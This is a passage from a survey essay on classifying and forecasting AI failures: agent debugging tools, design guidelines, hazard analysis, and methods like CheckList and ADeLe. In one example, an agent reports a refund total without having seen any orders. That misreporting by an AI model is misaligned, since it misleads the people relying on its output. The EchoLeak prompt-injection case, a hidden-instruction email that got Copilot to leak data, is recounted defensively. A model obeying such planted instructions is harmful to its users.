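The categories may be more useful for finding the step. The program's rules are organised by category, so the taxonomy serves as a list of things to look for, much as SHERPA's error modes do for an analyst reviewing a task. The program's scores are a rough guide at best. Among the 78 failures scored 0.95 or higher, the intervention repaired 24.36 per cent, only a little more than the rate for all 536.

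### Categories as feedback

A cleaner test of what categories add would compare an agent given free-text feedback on its failures with one given feedback in named categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) comes close to this. Its system, AdaMAST, builds a separate taxonomy for each agent system from that system's traces. On a set of 50 software problems, the coding agent SWE-agent solved 60 per cent with free-text reflection and 70 per cent with feedback from its taxonomy, a difference of five problems. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went from 64.0 to 70.7 per cent when it could consult such a taxonomy while it worked.

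This is the best evidence so far that categories help with more than locating the fault, but the benefit may not come from the categorization itself. Each category comes with a definition and typical signs drawn from many earlier runs. The agent may be benefiting from that information, which an unsorted list of past errors might also have provided.

*AgentDebug*, a system presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts an agent's errors by whether they belong to memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It looks for the earliest error that caused the later ones, gives the agent a correction and lets it try again. Task success rose by up to 26 per cent in relative terms, which would take a success rate from 50 per cent to 63 per cent. From the category, such as a memory error, a developer can learn which component to repair, but not what to change in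 it.

*AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, extends the idea into an open-source toolkit that detects an error, traces it to its source, proposes a recovery and runs the task again. Any gain from this rerun needs to be compared with the gain from simply rerunning the task.

A category narrows down the possible repairs more when it separates failures that look alike. *CUADebug* (2026) diagnoses agents that operate a computer through its screen, and it distinguishes perception errors from grounding errors. Suppose an agent should press "Save" but presses "Delete". If it misread the button, it made a perception error, and a sharper image of the screen might help. If it identified "Save" correctly but clicked in the wrong place, it made a grounding error, and the developer could let it select buttons by name instead of by position. Because the wrong click is the same in both cases, *CUADebug*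 has its model compare the screen with the action and work backwards from the end of the run to the step where the mistake began.

*AgentRx* (2026) attaches yes-or-no questions to its categories, and a language model must answer them before it chooses a label. Some of the answers point almost directly to a remedy. One question is whether the agent lacked a specific piece of information, such as a date or an account number. If it did, the agent should have asked for it. Another is whether any available tool could have performed the requested action. If none could, no advice to the agent will help, and a developer has to add a tool or have the agent decline the task. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes the aim as finding the exact moment when a run becomes unrecoverable. Finding that moment gives a diagnosis, but testing the diagnosis still requires changing something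 and seeing what happens. *Introspecter* does this for debates between models by altering an agent's state partway through and replaying the rest.

### Repairing a run or repairing the design

Most of this evidence concerns the repair of a single run. When SymTrace adds an instruction at the fourth step and the task succeeds, the system is unchanged and may make the same mistake on the next task. By contrast, Norman's design rules and Chapanis's rubber wheel were meant to stop errors from recurring, whoever the operator was.

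In one SymFail case, the category was accurate but did not show how to repair the failure. An agent had to add up refunds from a shop's website, but its settings still had a placeholder instead of the shop's address. The first request failed. The agent put "https://" in front of the placeholder, failed again, and reported a refund of 58.99 without having seen any orders. The correct figure was 406.53. The category was unresolved runtime condition, and the repair signal for that category is to solve the problem before continuing. The agent could not do that because somebody had to enter the address, which would also have repaired every other task that used the same setting.

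A runtime monitor that catches such failures can still be worth keeping permanently in a product. In that case, the 20.15 per cent figure estimates the share of failures it would rescue. The monitor would also require extra model calls and interrupt some runs unnecessarily. The experiment included only runs that had failed, so it doesn't measure these interruptions, which might disturb runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

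There is less evidence about design changes. It includes the repairs to ChatDev and AG2, which altered those systems for all later tasks, and part of the AdaMAST work, in which a program searched for better agent systems using diagnoses of failed candidates as a guide. Diagnoses written in taxonomy codes beat free-form reflection on all five benchmarks.

*Aegis* (2025) changes the agent's environment but not the agent. It examined 142 failed traces and recorded the first subtask that went wrong in each, ignoring errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. It used these categories to redesign the environment, for example by showing agents more of its state and having it do common calculations for them. Average success rose by between 6.7 and 12.5 per cent. An engineer could copy such a change before any failure occurs, whereas an instruction inserted into one run requires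 a failure to diagnose first.

The link between a failure's category and the design change it calls for is clearest when the output has the wrong format. A software engineer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) suggested separating syntactic failures, in which the output breaks a required format, from semantic ones, in which the format is correct but the content is wrong. Software can detect syntactic failures automatically, and a better interface can prevent many of them. Semantic failures require a person or another system to check the content, and the engineer reported that many failures in practice are semantic.

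Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of the first kind in *UniACE*, although their aim was to compare models, not to repair anything. In a test on database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, originally had to write its commands as free text, which the surrounding program often couldn't parse. Its score rose from 36.7 to 63.3 per cent with an interface that accepted structured commands. The traces suggest that most of the gain came from fewer parsing failures.

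On a set of customer service tasks for a shop, the same framework raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 20.0 to 55.7 per cent but lowered the stronger GPT-4o's from 61.2 to 28.7. GPT-4o tended to write longer replies, which delayed its commands or put them in the wrong format, so the framework apparently caused the kind of formatting failures it had fixed in GPT-3.5-Turbo.

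## Do lists of likely failures help designers before anything has gone wrong?

SymTrace and most other repair methods for agents start from a run that has already failed. Designers would rather deal with failures before a product has users, but few seem to have managed this in the early 2020s. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed 31 designers, user researchers and product managers who worked on AI products. Most had discovered serious problems during testing or after launch, typically because users reported errors, distrusted the product or didn't adopt it. One researcher's team learned mostly from an internal trial of the live feature, when changes were already slow and expensive.

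Interface designers and safety engineers have both tried to use lists of likely failures to find problems before they occur. Designers mainly want to know what the user will see and do when a model is wrong, while safety engineers want to know who could get hurt.

### Rehearsing a failure

For *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (2021), Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on language products at a large technology company. Teams there often built no prototypes or tested only cases where everything went well, because they lacked tools and time. Hong and colleagues built the AI Playbook in response. According to Microsoft's *HAX Playbook* page, a team answers a few questions about its planned system, and the tool generates success and failure scenarios likely to apply. The tool also explains how to simulate the system's behaviour with few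 resources.

Suppose a team is planning a voice assistant for the kitchen. One scenario might be that the assistant mishears a number. A colleague could play the assistant, set a timer for fifty minutes when the tester asks for fifteen, and see whether the tester notices. If not, the team might have the assistant repeat the time aloud. The team could learn this before training or choosing a model.

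The scenarios depend on the type of product, so they can't show how often a particular model will mishear. Hong and colleagues report that the Playbook could encourage teams to plan for failures, describe them in a standard way and discuss them with engineers. These benefits are worthwhile, but they don't show that the failures it generates are the ones users later encounter. Microsoft still describes the tool as a preview for language products such as chatbots and text prediction.

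The People + AI Guidebook, written by Google's research group on people and AI (PAIR), has a chapter on errors. Yildirim and colleagues' interviewees had used the guidebook. In the chapter's worksheet, *Errors + graceful failure*, a team brainstorms errors that users could encounter and records the stakes and type of each. The table gives the main types, with some invented examples.

| Type of error | What happens | Example |
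|---|---|---|
| System limitation | The system can't give the right answer, or any answer | A plant app meets a species it has never seen |
| Context error | The system works as intended but doesn't suit the user's needs | A phone suggests the route to work on a public holiday |
| Background error | The system is wrong and neither it nor the user notices | A search engine returns a false answer that the user believes |

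Background errors, which nobody notices when they happen, are the most useful entry for a designer because error messages can't help with them. Google PAIR points out that user feedback is unlikely to reveal them either, so the team needs a separate quality check. The X-ray model that missed disease at a new hospital would be an example if the doctors believed its results. But the worksheet only prompts a team to think of such errors, and a team that had never heard of scanner marks would probably not list them.

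In *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) moved these error types to an earlier stage, when a team decides what the software must do. They had found no previous research on requirements for AI that mentioned the need to address errors.

Yildirim and colleagues found that teams used the Guidebook not only to find errors but also to train coworkers, agree on vocabulary and win arguments about design. Eleven of the 23 teams had also written their own guidelines, often because they wanted examples closer to their work. A designer of medical software, for instance, wanted examples from medical imaging. Many interviewees thought the Guidebook had improved their products, but several found the improvement hard to measure. The interviewees were also likely to favor the Guidebook, since all of them had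 used it and about half worked at Google.

Some reported failures would not appear on any list of model errors. One data science team was trying to predict when the last search result would load. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results, so even a perfectly accurate prediction could have been useless.

### A grid for testing language models

CheckList, a method from the same period, is for teams that already have a model. It arranges tests in a grid (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*). The rows are language abilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events. The columns are three types of test, shown here for a model that judges whether a message is positive or negative.

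| Type of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known answers | "The food is not poor" should not come out as negative |
| Invariance | Changes something irrelevant and expects the same answer | Swap one city for another in a message to an airline |
| Directional expectation | Changes something relevant and expects the answer to move a certain way | Add "You are lame", which should not make the message more positive |

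The grid exposed failures that did not show up in ordinary test scores. Two research models were right on more than 91 per cent of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet failed many of the simple negation tests. Three commercial models failed on at least 90 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." These models are long out of date, but Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an experiment on the method itself, which is still informative.

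Eighteen people had two hours to test a model that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. Six had no special help, six had short descriptions of the abilities to test, and six had both the descriptions and templates for generating many similar sentences at once.

| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
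| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests that found a bug worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list alone. People without it tested mainly spelling and vocabulary, and none of them tried negation or the order of events. People with the list wrote more tests, and a larger share of those tests found a bug worth fixing. Dividing the averages gives about 54 per cent for the group with the list and 38 per cent for the group without help.

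This is unusually direct evidence that the categories themselves help. In the vending machine study, students trained in SHERPA or TAFEI also had a task analysis, and SymTrace gave agents a fault's location as well as its category. Here, the first two groups differed only by a page or so of descriptions. The groups were small, and participants graded the severity of their own findings, although an outsider's grades gave nearly identical totals.

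Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial models. The team had tested its model extensively and had its own benchmark for negation, but still found many bugs it hadn't known about. It also thought of abilities that were missing from the list, such as recognising that "there was no air conditioning" is a complaint. The list was incomplete but still useful, because it gave the team a starting point.

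Each CheckList test is a prediction that the model might fail, and the tester learns within minutes whether it does. But CheckList requires a working model, so it can't help with a design that exists only on paper. Ribeiro and colleagues also counted only the bugs that people found. Calculating a hit rate like those for SHERPA would require a record of the bugs that testers missed and customers later encountered.

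### The croissant and the cat

Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) tried a similar approach with designers and image models in *fAIlureNotes*. They listed 13 failure modes for vision systems, based partly on taxonomies of human error such as Norman's classification of slips, and built some of them into a tool. The designer marks what a model should detect in a picture and runs the model, and the tool labels the differences between the marks and the model's output as missed, false or unnecessary detections.

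While planning the tool, Moore and colleagues asked designers to imagine an app that teaches foreign words by naming the objects in a photograph. One designer pictured a tourist in a French café and gave the model a photo of a croissant, which it labelled a cat. The model had no category for croissants. Anyone who compared its categories with what a café sells could have predicted that it would mislabel a croissant, though surely not what the wrong label would be.

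Such failures were common. When ten other practitioners tried the finished tool, two-thirds of the objects they marked were outside the model's categories. A list of what users will photograph plays roughly the same role for this app as a task analysis does for a vending machine. Comparing that list with the model's categories would have predicted many of these failures without running the model.

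With the new tool, all ten practitioners produced notes on how the app should handle failures. With the model's standard web page, which let them upload pictures and see the results, none wrote or drew any, although five described patterns aloud. The comparison gives the new tool an advantage, because only the new tool has a space for sorting failures and writing notes. Moore and colleagues didn't build the app, so the trial shows that designers planned for failures but not whether users would have met those failures.

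### Hazards in which nothing has failed

Safety engineers use the term hazard analysis for any attempt to identify possible harm in advance, such as failure mode and effects analysis. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, held 11 interviews about such work and heard about time pressure, a shortage of tools, and methods that fit badly with modern software development. They identified, among other gaps, the lack of a tool to predict more accurately how likely a hazard is.

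An analysis that begins with failures can also miss hazards that arise when every part works. Ganesh Pai, who had objected to the mixture of categories in Microsoft's 2019 list, worked on this problem with Colin Smith and Ewen Denney. Their scheme, which Gupta (2020) explains in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, sorts a model's dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers saw similar behaviour during training and testing.

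| | Accurate output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar to behaviour seen in testing** | A car keeps the right distance from lane markings, but they belong to another lane | A car misjudges its distance from the markings by enough to leave the lane |
| **Unlike behaviour seen in testing** | An aircraft avoids a collision in a way that usually works but breaks a convention | An error that nobody saw in testing |

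In the aircraft example, two planes meet head-on. By convention, both turn right. An automated pilot that learned only from experience might turn left, because left works just as well in most encounters. It could then collide with a human pilot who followed the convention.

This scheme helps with repair, because a failure's row in the scheme affects when the designer must act. Developers can prepare for behaviour that resembles what they saw in testing by adding dangerous cases to the training data and penalising the model for getting them wrong. Behaviour that nobody saw in testing requires protection while the system is running, such as a monitor that can disconnect the model. The scheme doesn't tell an analyst what the unexpected behaviour will be. Smith, Denney and Pai use it to build a structured argument that a system is safe, which doesn't test how many hazards an analyst can foresee.

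System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, goes further from the idea of a broken part. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for complex systems, and Rismani and colleagues considered it alongside failure mode and effects analysis in their study of machine learning practitioners. The analyst starts from the losses to avoid, such as a death, and draws a diagram of what controls what. For each command in the diagram, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if the controller

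- doesn't give the command;
- gives it when it shouldn't;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could arise. The four questions resemble the military list of hardware failures and SHERPA's error modes for actions, but they apply to a command, whoever or whatever gives it.

### Working through a pedestrian detector

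Suppose a car has a camera and a model that reports the position of every pedestrian. Ordinary software uses the reports to decide when to brake. Each row of the table gives something the model might report, the hazard and a possible response. Moore and colleagues' list suggests some of the wrong reports, including a missed pedestrian and one labelled as a car. The last row comes from asking, as Smith, Denney and Pai do, how a correct report could contribute to an accident.

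| The model's report | Hazard | Possible design response |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | The car doesn't brake | A second sensor that can trigger the brakes by itself |
| Reports a pedestrian late | The car brakes too late | A lower speed where people are likely to cross |
| Labels a pedestrian as a car | The software misjudges where the person will go | Braking for any object in the way, whatever its label |
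| Puts a pedestrian in the wrong place | The car passes too close | A wider safety margin |
| Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | The car stops suddenly and the one behind hits it | Gentle braking at first, if there is room to stop |
| Correctly reports a person on the pavement | The person steps out after the software has judged the road clear | Slowing down near people at the kerb |

Applying the four STPA questions to the command "brake" identifies a failure that isn't in the table. The model might detect a pedestrian, then stop detecting them when they pass behind a parked van, so the car releases its brakes too soon. The designer could have the car keep braking until its sensors confirm that the road is clear.

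The effect of a lower speed is easy to calculate. A car's stopping distance is

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 21 metres to stop, assuming a delay of half a second and a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared. At 30 kilometres an hour, it needs about 9 metres. If the model first detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, the faster car hits them and the slower one stops about 6 metres away.

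The calculation doesn't depend on why the report was late. The cause might be mud on the lens, an unusual coat or too few wheelchair users in the training data, and nobody could list every cause in advance. But each of them leads to one of a few wrong reports, so a designer can prepare the car for those reports without predicting what will cause them.

The table would probably score no better than guessing on the sensitivity index for human error predictions, because it includes every basic way in which a report can be wrong. Its false alarms can still be acceptable to a designer who is choosing where to put safeguards.

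The table is much less helpful for deciding how many safeguards are enough. If either sensor can trigger an emergency stop, the car will miss fewer pedestrians but also stop for more people who aren't there. To choose a setting, the designer needs measurements of how often each error happens. Whether the model misses one pedestrian in a thousand or one in a million may determine whether the car should be on the road at all.

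### Why the causes still matter

The causes of a failure matter more to whether a second sensor helps than to whether a lower speed does. Suppose the camera's model misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, the two systems will both miss the same pedestrian about 10 times in a million.

But suppose half of the camera's misses happen in heavy rain, when lidar misses one pedestrian in five. Of the 1,000 people in a million whom the camera misses, 500 are in the rain. Lidar misses 100 of those and about five of the other 500. The two sensors now miss the same 105 or so people, roughly ten times as many as before, although the camera's overall error rate hasn't changed. The software that receives the reports can also be a shared weakness, because a second sensor helps little if the software wrongly discards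 both sensors' reports.

A taxonomy of causes can help a designer look for conditions that affect both sensors. In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) sort things that could contribute to a crash into three categories and 15 classes. The top level separates the car and its driver from their surroundings. Saffary and colleagues want developers to combine these elements into unlikely scenes for simulation. A tester could, for instance, simulate a scene with a pedestrian, heavy rain and a bicycle falling off the car in front, and count how often both sensors fail.

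They began with 588 crash records, but these clustered around a few causes, so they added cases from headlines and their own experience. They then checked whether the taxonomy covered the factors that contributed to each crash in another 117 reports, from January to September 2023. These crashes were not among the records used for the first drafts, so this is a better test of coverage than most taxonomies get. It doesn't test prediction, since a class such as "vehicle mechanics" can include many crashes that nobody foresaw.

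### Agents that can do almost anything

An agent that writes software can go wrong in far more ways than a pedestrian detector can. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of agent failures into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent handles a task. They divide cognitive errors into four types, borrowed from research on human error, and stress that the labels don't imply a human-like mind. Their example is an agent that adds payments to a website.

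| Type of cognitive error | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Observation | Overlook existing code and plan a duplicate |
| Understanding | Fail to realise that subscribers need regular billing |
| Decision-making | Build its own form for card numbers instead of using a safer ready-made one |
| Action execution | Leave out the code that handles errors |

A designer could go through these types for each step of a task, much as an analyst does with SHERPA. The table would be less useful than the one for the detector, because "overlooks something" is possible at almost every step. Listing the actions that could do serious harm would often be easier. If the agent cannot create a form for card numbers, for instance, customers are safe from that mistake whichever type of error would have led to it.

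Ezell and colleagues designed the scheme mainly to help investigators generate hypotheses about what went wrong in an incident. They don't test whether it can help predict failures. They apply it to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The system factor was that Copilot's software caught neither the instructions nor the outgoing data, and the contextual factor was the email itself. They could not identify the cognitive error. Copilot might have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or distinguished them and obeyed anyway.

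Blocking the outgoing data would have protected users in either case. Improving the model is harder without knowing which error it made, and finding out would require records of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, which the public doesn't have. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep such records by default for a limited period. The records contain private information and cost money to store, so a designer has to decide before the first incident what to keep and for how long.

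## Can any classification forecast where a model will fail?

A designer can list every wrong report a pedestrian detector might make and still not know which ones a particular detector will make, or when. Some researchers have forecast failures in roughly that much detail and checked their forecasts. They based these forecasts on how developers train models and on measurements of tasks, without using a list of failure modes.

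### A prediction from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where language models would fail from how the models learn, which is mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks, improbable answers and improbable questions, even where probability should make no difference. Biologists can reason about animals in the same way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, while scrub jays rely much less on buried food. A biologist who knew only this could have predicted that scrub jays do worse on tests of spatial memory.

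The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule. Picking the most probable answer to a question means picking the one with the highest value of

P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Decoding a simple cipher has only one right answer, so the first term should be zero for every other answer, and the second term, which is how common the answer is as text, should not matter. But a model estimates the first term imperfectly. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the correct but unusual sentence and 0.01 to a wrong but ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common, its score is higher, at 1 to 0.6.

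McCoy and colleagues tested this with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made a less probable version of each by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words of that version to make a third, even less probable one. A short program would decode all three versions equally well. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences and 13 per cent of the least probable ones.

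Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4.

| Prediction | Task | Accuracy in the common or probable case | Accuracy in the rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tasks are harder | Translating into Pig Latin, in its usual form or a rare one | 42% | 23% |
| Improbable answers are harder | Reversing the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Improbable questions are somewhat harder | Encoding a sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

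The errors tended towards ordinary English. When the cipher shifted letters by 12 places instead of 13, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

These predictions came from a theory of training, and the experiments could have contradicted them. However, McCoy and colleagues claim only that one kind of input is harder than another, not that a model will fail on it, and they deliberately chose tasks difficult enough to produce errors. A designer can use the predictions to identify which inputs to worry about, but not to estimate an error rate.

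The following year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. o1's training went well beyond predicting the next word, so the old pattern might have disappeared. The gap between common and rare tasks did almost close, but o1 still did worse when the correct answer was improbable. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable.

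The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, o1 sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but it did worse on reverse order when every word in the list began with "i". On some tasks, the only difference was in how much reasoning o1 used. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it generated far more text when using the second letters.

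Both models are long out of date. The o1 results suggest that the effect appears mainly near the limit of what a model can do, so knowing about it probably helps less in finding the rare errors of a model that is nearly always right. As a repair, McCoy and colleagues mention adding components that run ordinary code, which decodes an odd sentence as easily as a normal one.

### Eighteen scales and a forecast for each question

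A test score is an average, so it doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that forecasts success on individual questions. It rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales.

| Group | Scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 11 | Logical reasoning; finding details in a text; working out what other people believe |
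| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences; everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | How unusual the question is; how long a competent person would need |

A nineteenth number measures how hard the question is to guess. It is the percentage of random guesses that would be wrong, which is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

The levels are defined by human performance, so they don't change when better models appear. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a random group of 1,000 (10³) people should have about a 95 per cent chance of including someone who succeeds at level 3. At level 4, the group would need 10,000 people for the same chance.

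The method has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, following a written guide for each scale. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on.
2. The model under study answers all the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers find the level at which the model succeeds half the time, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. This level is the model's ability. For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.
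4. A random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, learns to turn a question's 19 numbers into the probability that this model will answer correctly.

The abilities from step 3 help people understand a model, but the random forest doesn't use them.

Zhou and colleagues measured the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecast gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. For a yes-or-no forecast, AUROC equals the sensitivity index used for human error.

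They compared ADeLe with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a language model trained further for this purpose, and the other was a random forest that used numerical codes for the words. The table gives averages over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Questions to forecast | ADeLe ratings | Specially trained language model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
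| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From whole tests left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings only matched the language model on familiar questions, although training with them took 4 seconds instead of 300 hours. They did better than the language model on unfamiliar questions, which matter most to a designer with a new product. The word codes did slightly worse than guessing on new tests, presumably because the model trained on them had learned patterns specific to the old tests.

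The forecasts lost more accuracy for reasoning models. The AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar questions to 0.83 on new tests for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the general decline to gaps in their question set, including a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, the scales will need harder questions every time models improve.

Some of the accuracy also has little to do with ability. A random forest that used only a question's unusualness, length and guessability scored 0.74 on familiar questions and 0.64 on new tests. Using only the other 16 measures gave 0.83 and 0.73, so the two sets carry much of the same information.

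Microsoft's web article *ADeLe* reports about 88 per cent accuracy in forecasting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure is very close to GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar questions, but AUROC is not the percentage of forecasts that came true. An accuracy figure would also need a baseline for comparison. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would have been right 71 per cent of the time.

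### Scales against categories

A designer can infer little about a test's difficulty from its category name. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another because the second is much more demanding. The names can also be inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues found that civil service exam questions that supposedly tested logical reasoning also made considerable demands on almost every other scale.

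They also compared their scales with two existing classifications, using a simple formula instead of the random forest. The formula subtracts each demand from the model's ability and converts the difference *x* into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The table applies the formula to an invented model and question, with only four scales.

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Result |
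|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The model will probably fail because it falls well short on scale B. The ordinary average of the four results is 0.67, which hides this shortfall. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.52 because a single low value pulls it down further. A compromise between the two averages ranked real questions best.

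With this formula, the ADeLe scales had an AUROC of 0.76. A classification by type of use, such as summarising or reviewing someone's work, scored 0.67. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort exercises from recalling facts up to evaluating arguments, scored 0.70. The comparison favours ADeLe, because its inventors ran the test and it used three times as many numbers. Both older schemes still beat guessing, so even a fairly crude classification of tasks contains some information about where models fail.

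Microsoft's lists and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would need a redesign before they could be tested this way. ADeLe rates a question before any model has answered it, whereas "reward hacking" describes something a model did, so a question can't be rated for it. The lists also contain no information about individual models, so they would give the same forecast for every model.

ADeLe doesn't have predictive power in the strict sense either. Like the formulas for over-optimisation, it depends on earlier measurements, since the finished model has to answer thousands of questions before ADeLe can forecast anything. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same ability estimates, which reduces the testing needed but doesn't help a designer who has no model yet.

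### Estimating accuracy after a shift

For distribution shift, researchers can sometimes forecast a model's overall accuracy without forecasting its individual errors. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of many image models on ordinary test data with their accuracy on data from different conditions, including satellite images and photographs of wildlife. The two were strongly correlated across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

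Suppose two models score 80 and 90 per cent on the usual test, and 60 and 74 per cent on photographs from a new region. A third model that scores 85 per cent on the usual test should then score about 67 per cent in the new region. A designer could use such estimates to choose between models without testing each one there.

The correlation was weaker in some cases, such as certain artificial distortions of small photographs and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Camelyon17 is the case most like the X-ray model that relied on a scanner's mark, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on the correlation. Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation, a mathematical model in which the correlation can weaken if the shift changes how features of the data vary together. Losing the link between the scanner's mark and disease would be roughly this kind of change.

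### Equal scores, different failures

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that models with equal scores on a standard test can behave quite differently in use. The training data and the test don't determine which of several solutions a model will learn, and the result can depend on something as minor as the random seed used in training.

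For example, a model that relied on the appearance of the lungs could have scored the same 90 per cent on the test as the one that relied on the scanner's mark, yet done far better at a new hospital.

This is compatible with the results of Miller and colleagues. A model that scores 90 per cent on the usual test will generally do better after a shift than one that scores 70, but the line gives the same forecast for two models that both score 90. Designers often have to choose between models with nearly equal scores, and for that they need a test that separates the possible solutions, such as showing both models the same X-ray with and without the mark.

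### What people expect a model to get right

Designers also forecast failures by intuition. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. Their judgements were consistent enough for software to predict, but models didn't always succeed where people expected.

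When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. Suppose a person sees a model solve a hard physics problem and concludes that it can be trusted with simple arithmetic, as a physicist could. The person then gives it arithmetic, and it gets some of the answers wrong. A weaker model would have failed the physics problem, so the person would not have given it the arithmetic.

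This is a problem for anyone who wants to borrow a method like SHERPA. An analyst using SHERPA decides which errors are credible, and can do so partly by imagining doing the step themselves. That works when the operator is a person, but it is a much weaker guide to a system that could decode one cipher but not another of equal difficulty.

A model's own ratings can also forecast its errors. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, such as the effort the task required and their ability to do it. The confidence ratings were usually too high. Ratings of effort or ability generally predicted errors better than confidence did, improving AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average.

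Those gains over confidence come from using whichever rating turned out best for each model, so a designer who had to choose in advance would probably gain less. The best rating also depended on the task, with effort working best for reasoning questions and ability or confidence for recall questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the ratings only as useful signals and take no position on whether the models can observe their own workings.

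### Coffee mugs and neon signs

By late 2026 the best models rarely failed on easy questions, but their remaining failures had a clear pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

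The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four independent questions all right only about 89 per cent of the time.

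Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. A designer whose product processes photographs therefore has good reason to test its visual perception most thoroughly. ADeLe can't yet help with this, because its scales cover only text.

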